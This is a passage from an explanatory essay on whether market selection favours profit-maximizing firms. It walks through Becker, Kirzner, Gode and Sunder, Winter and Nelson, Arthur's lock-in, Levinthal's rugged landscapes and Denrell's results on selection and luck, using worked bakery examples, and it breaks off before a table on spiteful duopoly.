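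Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker as writing that falling demand curves "result not so much from rational behavior per se" as from a principle that also covers much irrational behaviour. He made a parallel argument for firms. *Supply Theory* (Dasgupta, 2009) describes it as a response to evidence that firms often depart from profit maximization. Becker argued that the law of supply, under which higher prices bring more output, may still hold for the market as a whole. Firms need to avoid losses, much as consumers need to stay within a budget. According to the blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a higher price lets firms produce in more ways without making a loss.

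The bakeries in Enke's example show how close the match can be. Suppose that each picks its output at random from those that at least break even. At $2.50 the possible outputs run from 50 to 200, so the average is 125, exactly what maximizers would bake. At $2.90 the average is 145, which is again the maximizers' output. The match is exact because of the cost formula, and other formulas would give different amounts. But at $2.50 the random bakeries average only $37.50 a day above their normal return, while a maximizer earns $56.25. An economist who looked only at total output could not tell that they were giving up a third of their possible profit.

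### What random buyers do to Friedman's evidence

Becker's argument defends the law of demand against critics who say that people do not maximize, but it also weakens the evidence for maximization. If random buyers would buy fewer apples at a higher price, then the fact that real buyers do so is not evidence that they maximize rather than choose at random. Friedman had granted that many hypotheses always fit the same facts, and that economists must choose among them by simplicity and by how much each allows them to predict. Maximization may still be the better hypothesis by those criteria, but evidence for it would have to come from behaviour that differs between maximizing and random buyers, such as how consistent one person's choices are over time.

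Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six experiments that used Becker's random buyer as the rival hypothesis to rational choice. They judge the as-if defence "weak" in several senses and argue that it has harmed the design of such experiments.

### Kirzner: who changes the price?

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, argued that Becker had assumed, without saying so, that people have objectives, and that the changes in behaviour Becker described were really the market process at work. Kirzner first replied to Becker in August 1962, and Becker's answer and Kirzner's rejoinder appeared together in February 1963. Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet summarize the dispute in their introduction to the 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960).

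Becker's buyers react to a price that someone else has set. Suppose that bakeries bring 10,000 loaves to market at $3 and buyers who choose at random take 8,000. For the price to fall until all the bread sells, as it does in a textbook, some baker must see the unsold loaves and decide to charge less. Kirzner's point, as Marcus Shera puts it in an article for Econlib, is that not everyone can take the price as given, so at least some people must act on purpose.

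Shera adds the example of a mugger who stops a pedestrian with $5 in his wallet. A sensible pedestrian hands over the money because he can foresee what happens if he walks on. One who chose at random would be no more likely to hand it over than if the mugger were not there, since he could still either give up the money or walk on. Similarly, a bakery's rivals may respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, but until they do, nothing in the bakery's budget prevents the cut. Becker's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a random chooser to avoid an action when its harm depends on how others will respond.

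### Markets of random traders

Thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether a market could still work when its traders had no purpose. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they gave each buyer a value for the goods it could buy and each seller a cost for the goods it could sell. The traders made bids and offers in a double auction, in which a sale takes place as soon as a buyer's bid meets a seller's offer. In some markets the traders were business students, and in others they were computer programs that named prices at random between 1 and 200. One version of the program could name any price in that range. The other followed a no-loss rule, which barred it from bidding above its value or offering below its cost.

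Efficiency here is the total profit the traders earned divided by the largest total they could have earned. The students averaged about 98 percent over five markets with different values and costs. The random programs averaged about 78 percent without the no-loss rule and almost 99 percent with it.

A market of four traders shows why the rule matters. The buyers value the good at $100 and $60, and the sellers' costs are $40 and $80. The total gain is largest, at $60, when the $40 seller sells to the $100 buyer and the other two don't trade. Without the rule, all four eventually trade, and the total gain is only $40 whichever pairs form, because the two goods are worth $160 to the buyers and cost the sellers $120. Under the rule, the other two cannot trade once the $100 buyer has bought from the $40 seller. Random offers are also more likely to match that best pair than any other, because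 it can agree on any price between $40 and $100, while any other pair that can trade has a range of only $20.

The experiment partly answers Kirzner. Prices moved towards the textbook level within each trading period although no trader was trying to find it. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tended to trade early, and those who remained could agree only on prices near that level. But much of this result came from the auction's rules, which matched bids with offers and prevented every loss, whereas a real firm usually discovers a loss afterwards. The programs also learned nothing, so their prices were as erratic at the start of each period as at the start of the one before, while the students' prices settled down over successive periods.

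Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997), in *Zero Is Not Enough*, found that the agreement on price depended on the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. Random traders under the no-loss rule come close to the textbook price on average when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, meaning that costs rise about as steeply as values fall. In other markets their average price can be far off. Suppose ten sellers each have one item that costs them $50, and five buyers each want one and value it at $100. Sellers who wanted to make a sale would undercut one another until the price was close to $50. Random traders will deal anywhere between $50 and $100, so their average price must be higher. The market is still perfectly efficient once every buyer has bought, because buyer and seller together gain $50 from each sale whatever the price. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple rule for adjusting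 their profit margins to recent bids and sales, and prices then approached the textbook level in the markets where the random traders had failed.

Becker's buyers and these random traders therefore support a weaker version of the aggregate claim, that limits on spending and losses can make a market's totals move in the expected direction, and sometimes by the expected amount. They don't support the survivor claim. Gode and Sunder's traders never went out of business, and a buyer with a value of $100 was as likely to bid $95 at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, even if sellers had been accepting $60 throughout. They don't support the new-conditions claim either, because a trader whose value changed to $70 would still name prices at random, but from $1 to $70.

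## Winter and Nelson: firms follow rules, and selection works only under conditions

Neither Alchian nor Friedman had explained why a successful firm should keep behaving as it did when it succeeded. Penrose pointed out this gap in 1952. Sidney Winter, who began a dissertation at Yale in 1959, set out to find the other assumptions behind the selection argument.

### Penrose: firms have no genes

Penrose objected that firms have no counterpart of genes. An animal inherits most of its traits and cannot change them, so a trait that helps animals survive becomes more common. The owner of a bakery can change its prices, ovens and staff at any time, so we can infer little from its survival this year about what it will do next year. She also doubted that Alchian could leave out purpose, even temporarily. Bakeries compete because their owners want money, and an owner who didn't want money would have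 no reason to open a second shop after a good year.

According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Penrose distinguished two uses of analogy. One is only to make a dull analysis vivid, which she thought harmless and even indispensable. The other is to explain something, which requires reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. She thought Alchian's comparison was meant to explain and failed this test. She also worried, on political grounds, that biological language gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. In a footnote she cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". Her political worry is a good reason to be careful with Alchian's theory, but it doesn't affect whether the theory is true.

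Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy. This answers the complaint about biology but not the question about persistence, because selection, biological or not, works only if the selected behavior persists. Alchian's travellers met this condition only because he assumed that they never changed roads.

Penrose's other objection, which Gojon (2023) summarizes, was that if economists can work out which firms will survive, firms can work out how to make a profit and no longer need luck. This has some force against the story of the travellers, in which the economist knows where the gasoline is. It has less force against Alchian's predictions about wages, because an economist can know that a higher wage hurts labour-heavy firms more than others without knowing the most profitable mix of labour and machines, which a firm would need to know to maximize profit.

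Penrose became less critical of evolutionary ideas. In 1995 she praised their growth in economics and cited Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson, who had by then proposed something in firms that could serve as a counterpart to genes.

### What Friedman's argument left out

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, treated Friedman's paragraph on selection as a hypothesis and asked under what conditions it would hold. He built simple formal models of an industry in which some firms prosper and others decline. Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion proved sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

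One such issue is what a firm keeps constant. Friedman said that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be random chance. Imagine a thousand bakeries of equal size that each pick a price at random every January, with one in ten picking the best price. Those hundred grow by 10 percent during the year, and the rest stay the same size. The next January everyone picks again, so bakeries charging the best price again make up about a tenth of the industry, and this is still true after 20 years. If each bakery instead kept its first price, those charging the best price would make up 43 percent of the industry after 20 years and 93 percent after 50.

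Selection can work even if a firm's actions change, as long as its decision rule stays the same. For example, a firm that always sets its price at one and a half times unit cost may charge a different price every year. But the firm's profit depends only on the prices the rule has actually produced, so a good record gives no information about what the rule would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

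A more profitable firm also may not grow faster. Friedman wrote that a prosperous firm acquires resources "with which to expand", but it may not use them that way. If one bakery earns $12 a day and its owner takes it all home, while another earns $9 and its owner reinvests it all, the less profitable rule spreads. Selection then favors firms that combine profit with willingness to expand. The argument therefore needs an assumption about retained earnings, the profit that a firm reinvests instead of paying to its owners. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, associate Winter and Nelson with the version in which maximizers come to dominate because their retained earnings grow fastest.

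New firms help selection in Enke's argument, but Winter pointed out that they can also keep bringing back poor rules. Suppose that each year 10 percent of the bakeries with poor rules close, along with 2 percent of the good ones, whose owners retire. Newcomers replace them all, and half of the newcomers have poor rules. The share of bakeries with poor rules eventually settles at one in six. Selection continues, but many firms at any given time are still far from maximizing profit.

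Researchers can also survey firms before selection has finished. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 journal editorial, stresses that firms take time to open, change and fail, so the firms that exist at any moment may not be the ones that would remain at the end. If conditions change every five years and selection takes fifty, the industry will never be close to the end point that Friedman described.

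Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, used later evolutionary theory to revisit this critique, which he noted was much less well known than the essay it criticized. He re-examined the circumstances in which Winter thought selection could favour maximizers, then asked what "maximizing" means for a firm under selection. He found no straightforward answer. One difficulty is the time horizon. A bakery that trains apprentices may earn less than its neighbour this year but more in three years' time. If a slump next winter closes the shops with the least cash, the bakery that would have earned more in the long run closes. Anyone who claims that selection favours maximizers has to say over what period they maximize, and the period that matters for survival depends on when slumps come.

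### A firm that always charges 1.5 times its cost

A rule may also work well only in the conditions in which it survived. For example, a firm might make a product for 1 per unit and always charge 1.5 times its unit cost. At a price of P it sells P⁻³ units, so the elasticity of demand is 3. The markup formula from the start of the debate gives a profit-maximizing price of 1 × 3/(3 − 1) = 1.5, which is what the firm charges. Its profit is 0.5 × 1.5⁻³ ≈ 0.148.

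If the unit cost rises to 1.2, the firm raises its price to 1.8, which is again the best price because the best markup depends on the elasticity and not on the cost. An economist could watch this firm through decades of rising and falling costs and find that it always responded as a maximizer would. It would also have earned more than any rival with the same costs and demand but a different markup.

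Then the unit cost returns to 1 and demand changes to P⁻². The best price is now 2, which would earn 1 × 2⁻² = 0.25. The firm still charges 1.5 and earns 0.5 × 1.5⁻² = 0.222, about 11 percent less than it could. The loss depends on how far demand has moved:

| Elasticity of demand | Best price | Highest possible profit | Profit at a price of 1.5 | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 6% |
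| 3 | 1.5 | 0.148 | 0.148 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.385 | 0.272 | 29% |

The firm looked like a maximizer but was not one. Its owner is unlikely to notice, because when the elasticity falls from 3 to 2, the firm's profit rises by half, from 0.148 to 0.222. The owner sees the best year so far and cannot tell from the accounts that a higher price would have earned still more.

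The market will not necessarily remove the firm either. If the firm pays 0.1 in rent, its profit is 0.048 before the change and 0.122 afterwards, so it is safer than it used to be. The mistake would force it to close only if its rent were between 0.222 and 0.25, and a firm with such a rent would have closed long before, when it could earn at most 0.148.

A better-run rival might still outgrow the firm with the fixed markup. Suppose that both firms use their profits to open identical shops in new towns, and that the rival, which charges 2, grows by 10 percent a year. Ignoring rent, the firm with the fixed markup grows by 8.9 percent. If they start with equal numbers of shops, the rival will need about 216 years to have nine times as many, and demand will probably change before then. In actual markets, better firms may outgrow others more quickly or more slowly than this, and the rate has to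 be measured.

The survivor claim was true of this firm while the elasticity stayed at 3. The new-conditions claim was never true of it, but no evidence from that period could have shown this, because only cost changed. Organizational researchers describe a related "competency trap", in which a firm does badly in new circumstances because of what it learned in the old ones.

### Satisficing firms and the innovating remnant

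The firm with the fixed markup never changes its rule, but many real firms change theirs when they are in trouble. Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) built this behavior into a model of selection. The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions in organizations. A satisficing firm keeps its rule while results are good enough and searches for another only when they are not.

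Winter's model describes a competitive industry of many firms, each with its own decision rule. Profitable firms keep their rules and tend to expand. Firms that lose money shrink and look for a different rule. Their search can be crude, but it must have some chance of finding the better rules. A few firms, the "innovating remnant" of the title, keep trying new rules even when they are doing well.

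Winter proved that such an industry eventually reaches the textbook competitive equilibrium, even though no firm in the model ever compares all its options. The price falls to the lowest possible unit cost, the remaining firms just break even, and total output is what it would have been if every firm had maximized profit from the start.

The bakery example shows why the remnant matters. The best bakeries made bread for $5 a loaf, and nobody had tried the $4 method. Once competition has pushed the price down to $5, the remaining bakeries break even. If that satisfies them all, none will search again and the price will stay at $5. But if four of them keep experimenting, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of discovering the $4 method, there is an even chance that at least one will discover it within about 17 years. The discoverer makes $1 on every loaf and opens more shops, until the extra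 bread pushes the price below $5. The other bakeries now lose money, so they search too, or close. This can continue until the price reaches $4.

This proves the aggregate claim, which is much more than Friedman had done. But the proof requires that the best method be within reach of the firms' search, that successful rules persist, and that conditions stay the same until the industry has settled. The theorem shows only that the industry settles eventually. The model also supports a limited version of the new-conditions claim, since a change that causes losses starts a new round of search. But the firm with the fixed markup would not start searching. It faced no rival selling an identical product, and the change in demand raised its profit, so a satisficing owner would have left the price alone.

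Winter's article ended with what he called Schumpeterian competition, after Joseph Schumpeter, who saw capitalism as a process in which new products and methods continually displace old ones. If new methods arrive faster than the industry can reach equilibrium, the equilibrium for a fixed list of methods helps little in predicting the industry's behavior.

### Routines, search and selection

Winter developed this wider theory with Richard Nelson, who was interested in technical change and economic growth. They were colleagues at RAND, where Alchian had studied aircraft costs, from 1959 to 1961 and again in 1967. According to Winter, both men thought economists could not learn much from historians of technology as long as economic theory required every firm to choose the best option from a neat list of known possibilities.

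Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, based their alternative on routines. A routine is a decision rule in a broad sense, and covers how a bakery mixes dough and orders flour as well as how it sets prices. Routines last for several reasons. Much of what the bakery's staff know is unwritten, and they remember it by doing the work every morning. Each person's task depends on everyone else's, so it is hard to change one without disturbing the others. A settled way of working is also a truce between managers and staff, and an owner who tries to change it may revive old quarrels.

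This answers Penrose better than Alchian did. A firm's owner can change its behaviour, as she said, but changing it is costly and uncertain, so behaviour often persists long enough for selection to act on it. How long it persists in a given industry is an empirical question. A pricing rule, which an owner can change overnight, may persist for less time than a method of production.

Routines also govern how a firm invests its profits and how it searches for new routines. Search plays the role of mutation in biology, but it isn't random in the same way, since firms usually search because they want more profit and can copy a rival's success. A firm that finds a better routine can pass it on to its new branches. Winter and Nelson therefore called their theory partly Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquired during life.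 Their theory also includes the purpose that Penrose found lacking in Alchian's model, because firms pursue profit. But firms do not generally maximize it, since they start from where they happen to be and have limited knowledge of the alternatives.

### When the best rule wins

In the case most favourable to Friedman that Winter and Nelson considered, the price never changes, each firm keeps its rule for ever, and firms with more profitable rules grow faster. If two firms grow at yearly rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio of the first firm's size to the second's is multiplied by (1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂) each year. The firm with the most profitable rule therefore ends up with almost the whole industry, however small it is at first.

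The speed of selection depends on how much firms' growth rates differ. If half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 10 percent a year and half from firms growing at 6 percent, the faster group needs about 59 years to reach nine-tenths of the output. The industry's average growth rate starts at 8 percent and rises by only about 0.04 percentage points in the first year. The yearly rise is close to the variance of the growth rates (the average squared distance from their mean), so selection slows as firms become more alike. As in Alchian's argument, the rule that wins is only the best of those already in use.

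The assumption of a fixed price is hard to maintain, because successful firms add to supply as they grow. Winter and Nelson listed this among the "less obvious snags" for anyone who uses evolution to defend the orthodox theory. Winter and Nelson also warned, in a passage quoted by Blume and Easley, that the "relative profitability ranking of decision rules" may change with market conditions.

Suppose a large bakery makes 150 loaves a day at a total cost of $330, and a lean one makes 100 loaves for $200. Both cost the same to open.

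| Price of a loaf | Daily profit of a large bakery | Daily profit of a lean bakery |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $120 | $100 |
| $2.60 | $60 | $60 |
| $2.50 | $45 | $50 |
| $2.20 | $0 | $20 |
| $2.00 | −$30 | $0 |

At $3 the large bakeries earn more and expand faster. Their extra bread lowers the price, and once it falls below $2.60, selection favours the lean bakeries because they are now more profitable. An economist who studied the industry in its early years would conclude that the large bakeries had the better rule. In this example the price can settle at $2, with only lean bakeries left. In other cases the ranking may keep changing, and Blume and Easley later showed in a general model that prices can keep moving even when only maximizers survive.

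Growth can also fail to follow profit when a firm is big enough to affect the price. Such a firm may earn the most by limiting its output, so the most profitable firm in the industry may choose not to expand.

Winter and Nelson went beyond Alchian's caution. They saw no reason to expect the routines that survive an industry's history to be well adapted to new conditions, because that history tests routines thoroughly only in conditions that have lasted a long time or recurred often. The fixed markup, for example, had held up however costs changed, but that was no reason to expect it to suit other kinds of change.

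### Two replies to the evolutionary theory

Defenders of the orthodox theory can reply that some of these models produce the same long-run results as theirs. Winter's satisficing firms reach the textbook equilibrium, and in the fixed-price model the best rule takes over the industry. If the results are the same, an economist may as well use the simpler theory and leave out the routines.

This position is reasonable for an industry with many firms and stable conditions, and Winter accepted part of it. He compared the assumption of maximization to an engineer's approximation, which may be good for a particular purpose and still be a poor general theory. He thought a good theory of the firm would explain when profit maximization is "a reasonable working assumption and when not". The 1971 theorem does this for one kind of industry by listing conditions sufficient for the orthodox result. Anyone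 who cites the theorem to defend the assumption therefore has to show that those conditions hold in the industry in question.

Winter also complained that economists count a successful prediction in favour of maximization even when a rival theory makes the same one. In his example, an economist challenges a critic to find a hundred-dollar bill on the sidewalk. The critic will not find one, but any theory in which people like money and pick it up when they see it would predict that. Falling demand curves are another of his examples, and Becker had already shown that buyers choosing at random within their budgets also produce them on average. A maximizer and a firm with a fixed markup respond the same way to a change in cost, so telling them apart requires observing how they respond when the elasticity of demand changes.

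The other common complaint is that the evolutionary theory relies on simulation. For all but the simplest cases, Winter and Nelson used computer simulations of firms that search, invest and compete. They modeled the industry as a Markov process, in which the chances of each possible next state depend only on the present state. In one simulated economy, total output, wages and capital moved much as they had in the United States in the first half of the twentieth century, though none of the firms maximized profit. In their simulations of Schumpeterian competition, an industry of equal-sized firms tended to become concentrated, because productive firms earned more and found further success easier. This tendency was weaker when firms focused on imitating rather than innovating, and stronger when technology advanced quickly.

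A simulation shows what follows from one set of numbers, and it can be hard to tell which assumption produced the result. A modeller can also keep adjusting the numbers until the output resembles the real economy, so the match with American data is weaker evidence than it first appears. Some later work relies less on simulation. In *A Baseline Model of Industry Evolution* (1997), Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi mathematically derived some general properties of an industry in which firms differ and new ones keep arriving at random.

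The complaint matters more for Winter and Nelson's positive theory than for the case against Friedman. To explain why a particular industry became concentrated, they would need evidence that its firms search and invest as the simulated ones do. But Friedman's argument was supposed to hold whatever determined a firm's behaviour. One consistent model in which profitable firms grow and maximizers still fail to take over is therefore enough to show that his argument needs further conditions.

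## Path dependence: how early leads, local improvement and luck decide what survives

Later theorists built several models in which the outcome depends partly on accidents. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of early events as well as on which option is best.

### Choosing whatever is already ahead

W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) assumes that two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order. Each buyer picks whichever technology is worth more to him at that moment and keeps it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In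 by Historical Events* (1989).

Suppose the technologies are two kinds of oven, and that bread bakers and pastry bakers are equally common.

| Buyer | Value of oven A | Value of oven B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread baker | 10 + number of A ovens sold | 6 + number of B ovens sold |
| Pastry baker | 6 + number of A ovens sold | 8 + number of B ovens sold |

At first, bread bakers buy oven A and pastry bakers buy oven B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal chance at each sale. Once A is three ahead, pastry bakers prefer it too, and everyone buys A from then on. Bread bakers switch to B only once it is five ahead. A random walk that starts at zero reaches three in one direction before five in the other with probability 5/8, so B takes over in three markets out of eight, even though A is better for the average baker, by 8 to 7 when the same number of each is in use. On average, it takes only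 15 sales for one oven to take over.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so a lead makes it less attractive. If ovens worked this way, A and B would each end up with about half the market, whatever order the buyers came in.

A baker who buys B after it has taken over is making a sensible choice. If B is 20 ahead, a bread baker who went back to A would be 16 worse off. Each surviving baker may therefore be choosing the most profitable oven available, as the survivor claim requires, while the trade as a whole uses the worse one. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with limiting the belief that markets choose the best technology to certain conditions.

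New entrants do not solve this problem if they arrive one by one, since each faces the same gap. Many bakers would have to switch together, or someone would have to pay a subsidy larger than the gap. The market can also recover if the gains from adoption run out, in which case Arthur noted that both technologies may survive.

An early lead can protect a type of firm, just as it can protect a technology. Carroll and Harrison showed this in simulations in 1994, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens recount in *When More Selection Is Worse* (2017). Each superior firm put more competitive pressure on its rivals than each inferior firm did. But if the inferior type entered first and became numerous, its total pressure was greater, and it could drive the superior type out.

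### An urn in which neither colour is better

Early chance can greatly affect an outcome even when neither option is better, as a simple urn model shows. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. Kaniovski and Pflug model a market as an urn of this general kind, in which each ball is a unit of one technology and adding a ball is an adoption.

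After two draws, the chance that both were red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both were blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives the probability of drawing k reds, which is 1/(n + 1) for every k. So when the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain 1 red ball as 50 or 99, and in the long run every share of red is equally likely.

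The share also settles down. If 70 of the first 100 balls are red, red's final share will very probably be between 61 and 79 percent. An observer who arrived late might look for the advantage that produced this stable majority, but there is none. This result depends on adding one ball per draw. In *Time-Dependent Pólya Urn*, Sidorova (2018) studied urns in which the number of added balls changes over time. The share still settles at a random value, but in some of these urns one colour is certain to take over.

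If one colour is better, it can eventually overcome an unlucky start. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) proves that the colours with the highest average reinforcement end up with nearly all the draws. But this can take an extremely long time. Suppose each red draw adds 1.2 red balls on average and each blue draw adds 1 blue ball. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, red makes up nine-tenths of the urn only once the urn holds about 30 million balls. The urn can recover only because people keep drawing both colours, whereas in the oven market nobody buys the losing oven again.

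### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of an inferior technology winning is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David discussed in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters on his typewriter so that the type bars would jam less often. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 was reportedly 35 percent faster but never caught on. According to US Navy experiments that David cited, faster typing would have repaid the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

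Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that nobody had shown QWERTY to be inferior. They argued that the Navy had compared badly matched groups of typists, and noted that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. They preferred a 1956 experiment by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. The typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When Strong then trained them alongside a group of QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved more.

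This criticism removes most of the support for the keyboard example, although IIASA, the research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, has continued to present QWERTY as an inefficient winner. The criticism does not refute Arthur's model, which shows only that an inferior technology can win. Path dependence may also be harmless. Arthur mentioned a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, and nobody is worse off because the clockwise convention prevailed.

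Liebowitz and Margolis objected more generally that people who can profit from a better technology have a reason to help it through its early stages. Arthur excluded this by assuming that nobody owned the technologies or could set their prices. If a company owned oven A, it could win over the first pastry bakers with a discount of slightly more than 2. After three sales it would need no discount, unless B's maker had responded with one. Lock-in to an inferior technology is therefore most plausible where no one owns the better one, or where no one can yet tell that it is better.

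### Improving one step at a time

Arthur's buyers choose between whole technologies, but a firm consists of many choices that have to fit together. Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) models firms that try to improve such a combination gradually. Each firm has N features, each with two possible settings. A feature's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and the settings of K other features, and is drawn at random for each combination of these settings. The firm's performance is the average of its features' contributions.

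Levinthal varied K, which is how much a firm's features depend on one another. If K is zero, each feature has one best setting regardless of the others, so a firm that improves them one at a time reaches the best form from any starting point. When K is larger, a change that helps one feature can harm others. Performance then resembles a landscape with many peaks, and a firm on a peak does worse if it changes any single feature.

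For example, a bakery might choose between bread and pastry, counter sales and delivery, and all-round staff and specialists.

| Choices | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| Bread, counter sales, all-round staff | $12 |
| One of these changed | $7, $8 or $9 |
| Two changed | $6, $10 or $11 |
| Pastry, delivery, specialist staff | $20 |

Suppose each bakery keeps making whichever single change raises profit most. A bakery that starts with at most one of the pastry shop's features ends up at $12, and one that starts with two or three ends up at $20. If bakeries start at random, half end up at $12 and half at $20. Like Alchian's grasshopper on the wrong rock, the bakeries at $12 can't reach the higher peak because every single change would lower their profit.

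In Levinthal's model, firms that perform worse are also more likely to fail, and new firms replace them. Some new firms copy a survivor, and others start with random features. Selection reduces the number of firms on low peaks. But the peak a firm climbs depends on where it started, so its form at founding still affects its form much later, and several forms can remain in the population.

The number of peaks grows quickly. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes one landscape with N = 16 and K = 5, which has 65,536 possible forms and 296 peaks. The average form reaches 60 percent of the best possible performance, and the average lower peak reaches 81 percent. Local improvement therefore helps a lot but usually stops well short of the maximum. The survivor claim holds here only in the weak sense that survivors cannot gain from a small change.

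Variety helps more here than under increasing returns, because a firm on the highest peak does best no matter how few others have joined it. If all 296 peaks attracted equal numbers of firms, at least one of 100 random starters would have a 29 percent chance of reaching the highest, and with 1,000 starters the chance would be 97 percent. Newcomers with new combinations raise these chances, as long as selection doesn't remove them too soon. A bakery with pastry and delivery but all-round staff earns $10 and is one change away from $20. If a slump closes every bakery earning less than $11, that one disappears and those stuck at $12 survive. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) examined this kind of mistake.

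Copying can also move a firm off a low peak, if it copies enough. A bakery earning $12 would earn $20 if it copied the pastry shop completely, but only $9 if it copied just the pastry. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) uses a model in which each firm can observe ten others and starts copying only when no single change of its own would be an improvement.

Levinthal's results also bear on the new-conditions claim. When the environment changed, firms whose features depended strongly on one another failed at high rates, and their survival was closely tied to whether they managed a larger reorganization. Firms whose features were loosely connected could adapt through small changes. The close fit among its features that makes a firm successful in one environment can therefore make it harder for the firm to adjust to the next.

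### When tougher selection leaves less skilled survivors

In Borel's coin game all the players were equally good, but Denrell and colleagues assumed that some firms are better than others, and found that prolonged selection can still fail to favour the better ones. In their main model, half the firms have skill 1 and half have skill 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck, which it draws once and keeps for life. In every round the worst performers leave, so the performance needed to survive keeps rising.

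The result depends on how common extreme luck is. Suppose there are 1,000 firms of each kind. The first three columns of numbers below use a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, and the last uses a normal distribution.

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled firms left | Unskilled firms left | Skilled share | Skilled share if luck is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 500 | 60% | 63% |
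| 1 | 500 | 250 | 67% | 76% |
| 3 | 148 | 102 | 59% | 94% |
| 10 | 35 | 32 | 53% | over 99.9% |

With Cauchy luck, selection first raises the share of skilled firms and then lowers it. As the bar rises from 1 to 10, 93 percent of the remaining skilled firms fail, but only 87 percent of the unskilled ones do. An unskilled firm that passed the first bar must have been quite lucky, often lucky enough to pass a much higher one. Many skilled firms passed with only moderate luck, so they fail when the bar rises.

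The exact condition concerns the hazard function of luck, h(x), which is the density of luck at x divided by the chance of exceeding x. When the bar rises slightly from c, unskilled firms fail at a rate proportional to h(c) and skilled firms at a rate proportional to h(c − 1). If h falls as x grows, skilled firms eventually fail faster. For a normal distribution h always rises, so the survivors keep getting more skilled. The skilled share of survivors falls back to one half if luck is "long-tailed", meaning that the ratio of the chance of exceeding c + 1 to the chance of exceeding c approaches 1 as c grows. An extra unit of skill then makes almost no difference to who achieves an extreme result.

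The survivors in this model have the highest performance, and average performance rises throughout. But the survivor claim fails because their performance no longer shows which of them behave best. Someone who wanted to copy good practice would do better to study firms that had survived a moderate amount of selection.

The ordinary entry of new firms does not prevent the decline. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms. In each round, they replaced the worst tenth with newcomers, half of them skilled. With long-tailed luck, firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. The decline continued even when newcomers had a 90 percent chance of copying a survivor's skill level, and disappeared only when they always did so.

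A longer horizon helps select skilled firms if firms draw new luck in each round. With a fixed bar of 1 and fresh Cauchy luck, half of the skilled firms and a quarter of the unskilled ones pass each time. The skilled share is 67 percent after one round, 80 percent after two and 89 percent after three. If luck never changes, the same firms pass every round and the share stays at 67 percent. For the same reason, a developer who scores many AI workflows once and keeps the best one should test it again on new tasks.

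Denrell and colleagues did not show that average skill had declined in any industry. They thought the result applied mainly where luck could produce extreme success, as in trading or fashion, and contrasted this with the 100-metre dash, which a slow runner never wins by luck. Firms' growth rates seem to follow a distribution whose hazard function eventually becomes flat, so selection on growth would stop raising average skill but would not lower it. The conditions for a decline are more likely to hold in markets with increasing returns, like Arthur's, because an early accident can produce a very large and lasting lead.

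## When the fittest firm is not the one that maximizes profit

Early accidents, local optima and extreme luck can all keep the best firm from winning. But even quick and accurate selection can favour firms that do not maximize profit when survival or growth depends on something other than expected profit, such as a firm's lead over its rival or the cash it keeps in reserve.

### Giving up profit to get ahead

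A firm can give up some profit and still gain on its rivals if its behaviour costs them even more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called this behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it can make Friedman's argument fail when firms have market power, meaning that a firm's own output affects the price.

Suppose two bakeries serve a town. The price of a loaf, in dollars, is 12 minus the total number of loaves they bake, and bread costs nothing to make. The table gives the first bakery's profit and then the second's.

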